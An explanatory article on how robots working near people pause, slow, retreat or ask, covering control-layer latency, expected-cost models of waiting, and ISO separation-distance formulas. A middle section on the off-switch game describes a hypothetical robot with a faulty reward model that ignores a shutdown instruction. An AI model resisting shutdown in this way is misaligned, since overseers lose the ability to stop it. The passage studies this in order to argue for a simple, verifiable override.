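# Deliberate hesitation in robots that work near people

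## What deliberate hesitation is and where it acts in a robot

Deliberate hesitation is a pause, slowdown, retreat or request for guidance that engineers build into a robot for moments when it is unsure about a nearby person. Suppose a robot arm is reaching for a cup on a table when a person's hand starts moving towards the same spot. The person may want the cup or the spoon next to it, or may want the robot to leave the table alone. The arm has perhaps half a second to respond usefully.

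The robot can slow down and keep reaching, which gives the person more time to move clear and softens any contact. It can pause and hold its position until the person's hand is out of the way. It can retreat and leave the space to the person. It can also ask, aloud or on a screen, whether the person wants the cup. In factories, slowing and pausing are the most familiar responses. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes work cells in which a laser scanner measures the distance from the robot to the nearest person. The robot runs at full speed while the person is far away, slows proportionally as the person crosses an outer warning field, and stops when the person enters an inner protective field.

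A paused arm can still block a person reaching for a cup, which is one reason for a robot to retreat instead. In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 10,000 demonstrations of robot arms working with a person present. Whenever a collision was close, the operators pulled the arms back so that a robot trained on the recordings would learn to yield as its normal response.

The arm can err by carrying on when the person is at risk (a missed stop) or by halting or slowing when carrying on would have been safe (a needless stop). NVIDIA, which sells computers for robots, gives a warehouse example of needless stops, in which driverless forklifts loading a trailer mistake the cargo and the trailer walls for obstacles and slow to a crawl or stop. With the same sensors and predictions, a designer can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. For example, an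 arm that stops for any hand within a metre will rarely hit anyone, but it will also rarely clear the table.

An injury is far worse than a few lost seconds, but needless stops create pressure to switch the protection off. NVIDIA's remedy for the forklift is to switch off some of the protection under controlled conditions. External cameras watch the loading area, and the system mutes the forklift's own safety sensors while the area is empty and the forklift is inside the trailer. If a worker enters the area, the system turns the sensors back on. This avoids needless stops but relies on the cameras, so a camera error could now cause a missed stop. NVIDIA therefore adds a monitor that restores the onboard protection when, for instance, a light fails or steam covers a lens.

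### The layers and their speeds

The part of the robot that reacts to the hand determines which of the four responses the arm can make. Sensors measure where things are. A policy, usually a trained neural network, uses those measurements to choose the arm's next movement. Simpler robots use a hand-written planner instead, and some newer ones add a slower reasoning model above the policy. A motion controller converts the chosen positions into motor forces. A separate safety controller can slow or stop the robot regardless of what the policy commands.

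The figures below come from four sources. Zhang and Deng survey robot learning in *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026). Figure, which makes humanoid robots, describes its own systems in *Helix* and *Introducing Helix 02*. *Robot Safety Monitoring using Programmable Light Curtains* (2024) timed how long a robot arm took to stop after something crossed a sheet of laser light.

| Layer | Speed | Hesitation it can produce |
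|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 7 images a second for a laser curtain that follows a moving arm | None alone, but a blocked or faulty sensor can trigger a stop in another layer |
| Reasoning model | 7–9 updates a second in Figure's first Helix system | Asking; changing or dropping the task |
| Policy | 5–50 updates a second in most systems, 200 in Figure's | Slowing, pausing or retreating, if it has learned to |
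| Motion controller | Up to 1,000 updates a second | Slowing, holding still, giving way to a push |
| Safety controller | 374–475 milliseconds from intrusion to standstill on the arm that was timed | Slowing or stopping |

Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Developers train them largely by imitation of recorded demonstrations. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* that each demonstration starts with an instruction and ends when the task is done, and that some developers also delete the moments in which the robot stands still. Such data contain no examples of a robot responding to a situation by holding still. When Jang and colleagues gave six trained VLAs an empty instruction in simulation, all six started moving in every episode. No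 person was in the scene, so the robots did not fail to stop for anyone, but a policy that moves without any instruction is unlikely to pause on its own when a hand appears.

VLAs are also slow. One pass through the network takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, according to Zhang and Deng, but the joints need a new target at least 50 times a second. The policy therefore usually outputs a series of future movements at once, called an action chunk, which typically lasts half a second to two seconds. The robot executes this chunk while the network computes the next one. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) notes that robots often execute only about half of each chunk before replacing the rest.

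Chunks keep the motion smooth, but each successive action in a chunk relies on an older camera image. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives an example in which the network needs 100 milliseconds and the robot executes one action every 20. The first action uses an image that is 100 milliseconds old, and the next uses one that is 120 milliseconds old. If the chunk lasts one second and the robot executes half of it, the twenty-fifth and last action uses an image that is 580 milliseconds old. A hand moving at one metre a second covers 58 centimetres in that time. In the scene at the table, the hand could reach the cup before the policy has processed a single image that shows it moving.

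Until the next chunk arrives, only the lower layers can respond. The motion controller is fast enough to do so. China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect in April 2027, call for whole-body motion calculations at least every 20 milliseconds and recommend a joint control cycle of no more than one millisecond, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). But an ordinary motion controller has no information about people. When an unexpected obstacle blocks the arm, Zhang and Deng explain, a standard joint controller pushes harder as the arm falls further behind its target, until something gives way or a limit is triggered. Engineers can soften this by making the arm behave like a spring, so that a hand knocking against it moves it aside, but this helps only after contact. To slow down beforehand, the controller needs a measurement or a forecast of where the person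 is.

The safety controller has such a measurement, though often a very crude one. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe a safety system they built around a humanoid's work cell at Siemens. They divided the system into detection, evaluation and reaction. A light curtain detects that something has crossed the open side of the cell, a fail-safe computer evaluates the signal, and the robot stops. The system has no information about cups or intentions, and its designers want it that way because a simple device is easier to verify. Independence from the main control system matters as much as simplicity. NVIDIA runs its safety logic on a part of the chip with its own power supply and clock. The humanoid maker Agility Robotics explains in *Built for the Real World* that it added an onboard safety controller to step in when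 the main control system had a software bug or made a bad decision.

Stopping takes time even when the safety controller triggers it. In the light-curtain measurements, the arm's own driver accounted for about 300 milliseconds of the total, so faster detection alone would have saved little. Restarting can take longer still. In the Siemens cell, the robot stays stopped until an operator has cleared the area and confirmed the restart on a panel, whereas a policy could end a pause as soon as the hand withdraws. This is a practical reason to build hesitation into the policy too, because a robot that slows early will trigger the safety controller less often.

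### What the robot can be unsure about

The robot may not have an accurate position for a person's hand because something blocks the camera or a reading arrives late. Safety rules therefore add an allowance for sensing error to the required gap between robot and person. In a worked example in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), ten more centimetres of sensing error adds ten centimetres to the gap.

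The robot may instead have the hand's exact position and still be unable to predict where the hand will be half a second later. A better camera does not resolve this uncertainty, but waiting often does, because the hand's path soon shows whether it is heading for the cup or the spoon.

The robot may also be unsure whether the person wants it to clear the cup away, pass it over, or not help at all. Watching for longer may not resolve this, but asking can. This uncertainty is easy to confuse with uncertainty about the person's next movement because the term "human intent" covers both. But asking about the cup won't stop the arm from hitting a hand already in its path, and even a perfect forecast of the hand's path won't settle what the robot should do with the cup. Both kinds of uncertainty differ from incapacity. As *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) observes, a robot can be physically able to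 do a task while unsure what it is seeing or which action is appropriate.

*HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) is a simulated test of 37 tasks in which an animated person's actions affect the robot's work. The person may show what the robot should do, finish part of the job, hold an object the robot needs, or work nearby. Zhou and colleagues ran two hand-written controllers with the same grasps and motion planning. One of them also received the person's pose, the start and end of the person's actions, and the goal that followed from them. It completed 99% of episodes without a collision, and the other completed 48%. The difference varied widely by task. Without the extra information, the controller still opened a microwave every time, but it never succeeded at the safety version of taking an object from the person.

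The better-informed controller received position, activity and goal together, so the experiment cannot show which kind of uncertainty hurt performance most. It does suggest that knowledge of the person can matter as much as skill with objects, at least in tasks that Zhou and colleagues chose for that purpose.

### Safety function, decision and signal

Someone watching the arm stop short of the cup cannot easily tell which layer stopped it, but the difference matters a great deal to engineers. A stop that counts as a safety function must happen whenever a stated condition holds, and its designers must be able to estimate how often it will fail. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens emergency-stop design in which the evaluation part has a calculated rate of five dangerous failures per billion hours. Evidence about learned policies is quite different. Song and colleagues, for instance, scored each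 of their trained policies over 20 trials per task, which is reasonable for comparing training data but not nearly enough to establish a rare failure rate. Daniele Pucci, chief executive of the humanoid maker Generative Bionics, makes the same distinction in Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), where he says that being clever on average does not make a machine safe in the worst case.

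A policy or planner can also decide to hesitate by weighing the task against the chance of getting in someone's way. This lets the robot use context that a light curtain does not register, such as a pointing finger or a half-finished job, and makes it possible for the robot to retreat or ask. But the decision can be wrong in ways nobody has quantified, so a designer who relies on it near people still needs a lower-level safety function.

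People interpret a robot's stop as a signal, whether or not anyone designed it as one. People use hesitation themselves to negotiate who goes first or to show that they are unsure, as *Dance2Hesitate* (2026) notes, and they interpret robots the same way. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of robots in transit spaces, describes a robot that stopped in front of pedestrians for a few seconds. They took the stop as an invitation to pass and began to walk round it, but the robot started moving again and they had to hurry past. The robot had not been yielding, but the pedestrians could not tell that from its behaviour.

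### Why the question is pressing in 2026

Humanoid makers have so far avoided much of this problem by keeping their robots behind barriers. Agility Robotics has done so with every humanoid it has deployed, and its Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, is the first it has designed to work near people without barriers. The change is partly meant to save floor space. In Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the company's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, argues that a warehouse cannot hold 150 robots if each needs its own plexiglass enclosure. According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), a Chinese government programme launched in June aims to have humanoids regularly deployed in representative settings by the end of 2026 and to build the capacity to deploy them at the scale of 10,000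 units.

Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that safety standards have not kept up with the technology. Beijing Daily reports that new Chinese standards suggest a top speed of 0.5 metres a second for a humanoid close to people, about half an adult's strolling pace. Agility Robotics is helping to write an international safety standard for robots that must balance to stay upright, but the standard is unfinished.

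The policies that control these robots are learned mostly from recordings of robots working alone. Song and colleagues remark that a robot cannot learn to pause for a reaching hand if the recordings never show one. A humanoid also cannot rely on the oldest way of making a machine safe, cutting its power. Ding and colleagues point out that a walking robot without power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop should protect.

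## When waiting or deferring is better than acting

Whether the arm should pause for the hand depends on how likely a collision is, how bad it would be, and how much a pause would change either. Suppose a collision has a probability of 0.05 and is as bad as losing 100 seconds. Carrying on then has an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5 seconds. If waiting one second cuts the probability to 0.01, because the hand usually moves clear in that time, the expected loss is 1 second for the delay plus 0.01 × 100 = 1 second for the remaining risk. The total is 2 seconds, so the arm should wait.

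Now suppose the probability starts at 0.01 and waiting only halves it. The expected loss is 1 if the arm carries on and 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 if it waits, so it should carry on. In general, waiting is better when (*p* − *q*) × *C* > *w*, where *p* is the probability of a conflict now, *q* is the probability after a pause, *C* is the loss from a conflict and *w* is the loss from the pause. However high the risk, a pause helps only if it brings information that changes what the robot does next or gives the situation time to change.

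A high count of needless stops doesn't prove that a robot is too cautious. In the first example, pausing is the right choice even though 95 of every 100 pauses are needless. The same calculation also limits how long a pause should last. After the first second, the remaining risk is worth 1, so pausing for another second could at best break even.

Slowing down can be better than both options. If the arm runs at half speed for that second, it loses only half a second of progress, a penalty of 0.5. It also has a quarter of the kinetic energy, so suppose the penalty for contact falls from 100 to 25. The table is based on the pessimistic assumption that slowing down does not make contact less likely.

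| Option | Expected cost, conflict probability 0.05 | Expected cost, conflict probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 5 | 1 |
| Wait one second | 2 | 1.5 |
| Half speed | 1.75 | 0.75 |

In practice, slowing usually makes contact less likely too. But the result depends on slower contact doing less harm, which may not be true if the arm is holding a knife or can trap the hand against the table. Slowing also doesn't help the robot find out whether the person wants the cup cleared.

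### The price of a question

A robot that is unsure what a person wants can ask. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) explains when a program should ask. Its example is LookOut, an email assistant that estimated the probability that a user wanted to schedule a meeting and then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar, whichever had the highest expected value.

The same method applies to the cup. If the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong choice 0, clearing the cup has an expected value of *p*, the probability that the person wants it cleared, and leaving it has an expected value of 1 − *p*. Asking is worth 0.75 in either case, less than 1 because it interrupts the person. The robot should leave the cup when *p* is below 0.25, clear it when *p* is above 0.75, and ask in between. If the person is on the phone and asking is worth only 0.6, the robot should ask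 only when *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6. If asking is worth less than 0.5, it is never the best option.

The disruption caused by requests for confirmation also depends on how many robots make them at once. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively.

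### Deferring to a person's judgement

Asking a person helps a robot only if the answer is useful. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied this in *The Off-Switch Game*, using a simple model in which a robot is unsure whether an action would benefit a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

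Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a person who always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when the person judges correctly, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the action could turn out either good or bad. This holds even if the robot is 99% sure the action is good, though the gain is then small.

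The proof is close to an older theorem about information, which Neth sets out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). An agent that maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly can't expect to do worse by learning before it chooses, if learning is free. Near people, learning is rarely free, so a robot has to weigh what it would learn against the drawbacks of the delay. Neth adds that an agent that gives extra weight to worst cases may prefer not to learn, because new evidence can mislead. Building in extra caution may therefore not always make a robot more willing to wait.

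Human error weakens the case for deferring. If the person makes the wrong choice at rate *e*, the robot misses some good actions and carries out some bad ones, so deferring is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*. This is less than 2, the value of acting without deferring, once *e* exceeds 0.4. When good and bad outcomes are equally large, as here, and the robot leans towards acting, deferring is better only if the person is wrong less often than the robot would be. For example, a robot that is right 95% of the time gains from deferring only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time.

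Real people presumably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. For a person of this kind, *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) derives an exact threshold for when a robot should wait. If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and *β* measures how erratic the person is, then waiting is at least as good as the alternatives exactly when |*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/(2*β*). With *μ* = 2 and *σ* = 4, the robot should wait for a fairly reliable person (*β* = 2, limit 4) but not for an erratic one (*β* = 5, limit 1.6). In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. They also warn against programming a robot with more doubt than the evidence supports, because it will defer readily but get little done.

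The robot can also mishear a good answer. In one of Neth's examples, the value of booking an expensive hotel is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so an assistant is 90% sure that its user wants it. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if the assistant always understands the answer. If it confuses yes and no just over 1% of the time, it would do better not to ask.

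Sometimes the robot knows something important that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. Running the older code on the wrong version does little damage, but running the newer code on the wrong version crashes the computer. Always asking is worth 1 on average, while running the older code without asking and asking only about the newer code is worth 1.75. The assistant does best when it asks only in cases where a mistake would be serious and the user's knowledge can prevent it.

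Deferring to a person can lead a robot to abandon a correct decision if the person gives a wrong answer. In January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The taxi asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the taxi drove past the bus, according to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Nobody was hit. Waymo had already agreed to a recall over taxis that slowed or stopped for school buses and then kept going, but that problem came from a software fault rather than an assistant's mistake (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*,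 2025).

### When the robot has the wrong model of what people value

We have assumed so far that the robot judges its own uncertainty accurately. Critics of the off-switch game have focused on what happens when it doesn't.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues that if people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own aims, a robot that infers those aims from past orders can do better than one that follows each order literally. But this assumes that the robot's model includes everything the person cares about. In simulations where the model lacked some of the features that determined the person's preferences, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant extra features, the robot was more obedient and still outperformed one that always obeyed.

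At the table, a robot's model might track tidiness and speed but be unable to represent that a cup holds someone's medicine. The robot would then judge an order to leave the cup alone to be a mistake. Milli and colleagues propose that the robot obey for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and test whether its model can explain each order on its own. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. For now, they advise erring towards obedience.

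Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that even this relies on too much of the robot working properly. In his example, a programming error gives the robot a 10% chance of having the wrong sign in its reward function. In half of those cases, the robot ignores an instruction to shut down because it wrongly calculates that carrying on is better, and it does something worth −50. Those cases alone lower the average result by 2.5, while the best possible result is only 2, so no set of orders can make the robot worth using. If the engineers instead hard-wire the robot to obey the shutdown command, the person can achieve an average of 0.9.

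Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, simple module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the program is wrong. The safety controller in a robot cell is one example. He also shows that the benefit disappears if the robot can avoid situations where the override works, so the override has to cover everything the robot can do. Today's arm policies don't reason about their off switches, and the off-switch game is useful to them mainly for calculating when a person's judgement is worth waiting for. Carey's point about faulty models applies to them directly, since a policy that misjudges a hand will also misjudge whether to stop for it.

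### A robot that hesitated to gain time

Most of these results come from theoretical models, but *Managing Human-Robot Engagement with Forecasts and… um… Hesitations* (Bohus and Horvitz, 2014) tested the value of waiting in encounters with passers-by. A small humanoid robot stood by the lifts in a Microsoft building and gave visitors directions. It often couldn't tell whether someone who turned away was leaving or just looking where it had pointed. It could therefore cut people off by saying goodbye too soon, or keep talking to people who were already walking away.

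Bohus and Horvitz first wrote a cautious rule that used a person's distance from the robot, how still they stood and whether they were looking at it to detect a departure only once it was clear. They ran the robot with this rule for five days. Then they used the recordings, without labelling them by hand, to train a model that predicted from earlier cues whether the rule would detect a departure within the next five seconds.

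The robot compared the predicted probability that the person would leave with three thresholds. Below the lowest threshold, it took its turn and spoke. Between the lowest and the middle, it stretched out a filler such as "So…" while it gathered more evidence. Between the middle and the highest, it paused silently, and above the highest it said goodbye. It could use at most two fillers and a silent pause in a row before it had to speak. If the person turned out to be staying, it sometimes apologised for the delay.

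The field trial lasted 19 days and produced 509 usable conversations. For each conversation, the robot picked at random between the cautious rule and the forecast, with or without hesitation. An annotator watched the recordings and marked how each conversation ended. "Costly" endings were mainly those in which the robot kept talking to people who were leaving.

| Version | Costly endings | Premature endings |
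|---|---|---|
| Cautious rule | 47.4% | 12.0% |
| Cautious rule with hesitation | 40.7% | 12.2% |
| Forecast | 41.6% | 16.8% |
| Forecast with hesitation | 22.7% | 17.2% |

Hesitation alone reduced the rate of costly endings by about 7 percentage points and the forecast alone by about 6, but together they reduced it by nearly 25. This fits the expected-cost argument well, because a pause is more useful when the robot has a good way to use the evidence that arrives during it. The drawback was some extra premature goodbyes, some of which happened because the robot misheard a "yes" as a "no", not because of the forecast.

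The annotator judged 81% of the hesitations acceptable. The unacceptable ones kept people waiting for an answer, seemed to interrupt them, or made people who were leaving stop and turn back. The study is limited because Bohus and Horvitz set several of the thresholds by eye and compared the forecast with a rule they had deliberately made slow to detect departures. Mistakes in the trial caused awkward moments at worst, so it can't show whether the approach is good enough when a mistake means hitting someone's hand.

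### Safety as a fixed limit

Many people would object to weighing that blow against time saved at all. They would treat safety near people as a constraint that the robot must meet before speed is considered. One reason is that small savings add up. Suppose a company treats an injury as equal to a million lost seconds, about twelve days. A fleet of 10,000 robots that each save 100 seconds a day would then save enough time to justify an injury every day. Another reason is that the person who gets hurt is often not the one who gains the time.

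A distance limit is also more practical than the expected-cost comparison because it needs only a distance measurement, which is much easier to check than a probability of conflict. Small errors in that probability matter when it is multiplied by a very large cost. If a policy estimates 0.001 when the true probability is 0.05, the comparison firmly favours carrying on. This is Carey's argument for the small override module, applied to a moving arm.

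A threshold that designers set directly still implies a model of losses and benefits, as Horvitz observed, even if nobody writes that model down. If an arm pauses whenever the probability of conflict exceeds 0.02, and a pause removes the risk entirely, its designer has in effect treated a conflict as 50 times as bad as a pause. Certified safety functions also fail at some rate, and somebody has to decide what rate is acceptable. A limit of zero risk would leave many robots unable to move near people, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

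Each argument seems right for a different kind of decision. A fixed limit makes sense where the harm is severe and a simple sensor can detect whether the robot is within the limit. Within that limit, comparing expected costs can determine whether the robot should pause, slow down or ask, and for how long. The choice of what to limit affects which actions are allowed. In the first example, requiring the probability of contact to stay below 0.02 rules out running at half speed, which had the lowest expected cost, and leaves only waiting. A limit on the force of contact might allow half speed.

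The school bus case needed a fixed rule. Texas law requires drivers to stay stopped for a bus with its signals on, however unlikely it is that a child will step out. The taxi followed this rule at first but stopped following it after one mistaken answer. But a car that stays put regardless of the answer could block the road indefinitely if it mistakes a parked bus for a loading one. A reasonable compromise is to let anyone's answer make the robot more cautious, but to require stronger evidence, such as a second check, before an answer can lift a safety rule.

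### When both sides wait

The person's behaviour may also depend on the robot's, which the discussion above leaves out. The person at the table may have stopped too, to let the arm go first. Each is then waiting for the other to move, so neither learns anything by waiting, and the pause has become a pure loss by the test at the start of this section.

A random delay is a poor way to resolve a standoff between a robot and a person. If each side has an even chance of moving in any given second, a third of these standoffs will end with both moving at once. Settling in advance who gives way is safer. If the robot always retreats, the person gets a clear path and the robot loses a few seconds. Retreating works because, unlike standing still, it changes the situation the person sees.

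The robot also needs a limit on how long it hesitates. The directions robot spoke once it had used up its pauses, which was harmless. An arm should back away or ask when its time runs out, because if it resumed its reach, it could hit a person who has just decided to go first.

Robots can hold each other up in the same way. During the San Francisco power cut, some stopped taxis blocked other taxis. According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a law school centre, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Conversely, Agrawal and colleagues prove that two robots that would each wait for a person's approval when alone may stop waiting when they operate together, if the value of one robot's action depends on what the other does.

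## Speed and separation monitoring as the standards define it

Under speed and separation monitoring (SSM), the robot always gives way when it and a person come close to each other. A safety function measures the gap between them and slows or stops the robot so that it can come to a standstill before the person reaches it. The protective separation distance is the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop in time.

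Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) aims to prevent contact between people and a moving robot, so the robot can move fast while people are far away but has to stop when they come near. The main alternative, power and force limiting, permits contact but caps its force and pressure at levels the human body can tolerate.

### From specification to standard

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, named speed and separation monitoring (SSM) as one of four ways for people and robots to share a space but gave no details. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2016) supplied the formula for SSM in a supplement, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. For nine years, the companies that install robots had to combine the two documents themselves. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026)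 compares the 2011 edition with its successor clause by clause.

In February 2025, ISO (2025) moved most of the specification into ISO 10218-2, the part of the standard that deals with complete installations. The separation formula is now in Annex L, which is normative, so an SSM installation must follow it to comply. Annex M gives the limits on contact force and pressure for 29 regions of the body. This annex is only informative, but the main text refers to it, and Hartmann and colleagues note that installers who rely on force limiting must now measure the contact forces. The handbook for an SSM cell must also give its stopping distances.

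The new edition no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". ISO applies "collaborative" only to a whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the task, because an arm handing over a box of tissues poses a different risk from the same arm holding a hot metal bolt. ISO last confirmed the 2016 specification in 2022 and now lists it as due for revision.

The standard applies to workplaces such as factories, laboratories and warehouses, where the public has no access and the people present are working adults. It excludes household products, service robots that the public can approach, medical robots and machines that lift people. A designer of home robots can still use the formula, and ISO suggests that the principles may be useful outside the standard's scope, but the designer cannot cite compliance with the standard as evidence that the robot is safe.

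The standard counts an arm on a mobile platform as an industrial robot but does not cover hazards from the platform's movement. Humanoids raise a further difficulty because their stopping time depends on balance and stride, and they can walk towards the boundary that protects people. Ding and colleagues therefore gave the distance for their Siemens cell as a worst-case bound and did not claim it was certified.

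### The distance, term by term

The protective separation distance is a sum of six terms, which Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, reproduce from ISO/TS 15066:

*S* = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*ᵣ

*S*ₕ is the distance the person covers from when they are detected until the robot has stopped. *S*ᵣ is the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake, while the sensor and the safety controller are still reacting. *S*ₛ is the robot's braking distance.

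*C* is the intrusion allowance, the distance a hand or arm can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it. Ding and colleagues calculate it for a light curtain as 8 × (*d* − 14) millimetres, where *d* is the curtain's detection capability in millimetres. A curtain that reliably detects objects 30 millimetres wide adds 128 millimetres to the separation distance.

The last two terms are the uncertainties in the person's position and the robot's. According to *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*, the robot's is typically about a tenth of a millimetre, which is small enough to ignore. The person's is larger because it depends on the sensors, for example a scanner's resolution.

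Suppose an arm is moving towards a person at 1 m/s while the person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 m/s² and a margin of 0.25 metres for an industrial arm. The margin covers the intrusion allowance and both uncertainties. After the 0.15-second reaction time, braking from 1 m/s takes 0.4 seconds, so the person can walk for 0.55 seconds before the arm stops.

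| Term | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.40) | 0.88 |
| Robot's travel while reacting | 1 × 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Robot's braking distance | 1² ÷ (2 × 2.5) | 0.20 |
| Allowance and uncertainties | fixed margin | 0.25 |
| Protective separation distance | sum | 1.48 |

The person's travel makes up more than half of the total separation distance, and the arm moves only 35 centimetres. A faster arm needs a much larger distance, 2.87 metres at 2 m/s, because it travels further while stopping and takes longer to stop, which gives the person more time to walk.

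The walking speed comes from another standard, ISO 13855, which ISO (2024) revised in November 2024. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives the current values as 2.0 m/s for hands and arms and 1.6 m/s for walking. If the distance calculated with 2.0 m/s is above half a metre, the designer may recalculate with 1.6 m/s, but the final distance must be at least half a metre. In the example, 2.0 m/s gives 1.70 metres, so the designer may use the 1.48 metres calculated with 1.6 m/s.

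ISO 10218-2:2025 still refers to the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, and under ISO's rules a dated reference applies only to that edition. This doesn't affect the example, because the 2010 edition also uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. The newer edition of ISO 13855 adds material that mobile robots need, including a way to calculate the distance when the machine is moving and the direction of a person's approach is unknown. It also defines a broader function, speed and separation control, which lets a machine keep its distance by changing its path as well as its speed. Yielding by moving aside would fit that definition.

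The other inputs can change after installation. Heat, heavier loads, wear and dirty sensors affect how quickly a robot reacts and brakes. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* works through a case in which the reaction takes 60 milliseconds longer, braking weakens to 1.2 m/s² and the sensing error grows by 10 centimetres. The required distance rises from about 1.90 to 2.86 metres, and weaker braking accounts for 0.70 metres of the increase. A 2-metre gap that was enough when the robot was new would now be 86 centimetres too short. The stopping tests used to calculate the distance therefore have to be repeated to keep it reliable.

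### The speed permitted at each gap

A controller can also use the formula in reverse, measuring the gap and calculating the highest speed from which the robot could still stop in time. If *d* is the gap, *v*ₕ the person's speed, *a* the braking rate, *T* the reaction time and *C* the whole margin, the permitted speed is:

*v* = √(*v*ₕ² + (*aT*)² + 2*a*(*d* − *C*)) − *aT* − *v*ₕ

At a gap of 0.8 metres, the square root is √(2.56 + 0.14 + 2.75), or about 2.33. Subtracting 0.375 and 1.6 leaves a speed of about 0.36 m/s. The table compares this with the speed the arm could use if the person were certain to stand still until the arm had stopped.

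| Gap (metres) | Permitted speed if the person approaches at 1.6 m/s | Permitted speed if the person stands still |
|---|---|---|
| 1.48 | 1.00 m/s | 2.13 m/s |
| 1.20 | 0.75 m/s | 1.84 m/s |
| 1.00 | 0.56 m/s | 1.60 m/s |
| 0.80 | 0.36 m/s | 1.33 m/s |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.78 m/s |

The permitted speed reaches zero at a gap of 0.49 metres, because the person could walk 24 centimetres during the reaction time and the margin adds another 25. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, explain that a system that does not measure the person's speed has to assume 2.0 m/s at gaps below half a metre, since a hand can move faster than a walking body. At that speed the arm would need a gap of 55 centimetres to move even slowly, so in practice it has to stop once the gap falls below 50 centimetres, one centimetre earlier.

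### What the formula leaves out

The formula has no term for intent. One person may be reaching for the cup, another walking past the table and a third standing at it reading a message. If each is 0.8 metres away and the system does not measure their speed, the arm may move at 0.36 m/s in all three cases. The calculation treats everyone as walking straight at the robot until the robot stops.

Speed and separation monitoring doesn't predict what a person will do, so it can't get a prediction wrong. An engineer can check the result by measuring distances and stopping times. If the sensors and brakes perform as specified and nobody approaches faster than the assumed speed, the robot will stop before anyone reaches it.

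People can move faster than the assumed speed, though. ISO 13855 excludes running, jumping and falling, and covers only the protection of people aged 14 and over. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 1.65 metres in the 0.55 seconds the example arm needs to stop, which is more than the separation distance. Rules can make running rare in a factory but not in a home with small children, which is one good reason not to use the same numbers there.

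Ignoring intent makes the arm slow down or stop when it doesn't need to. If the person reading a message were certain to stay put, the arm could safely move at 1.33 m/s, nearly four times the permitted speed. If someone sits at the table with a hand 40 centimetres from the arm, the arm has to wait until the hand moves away.

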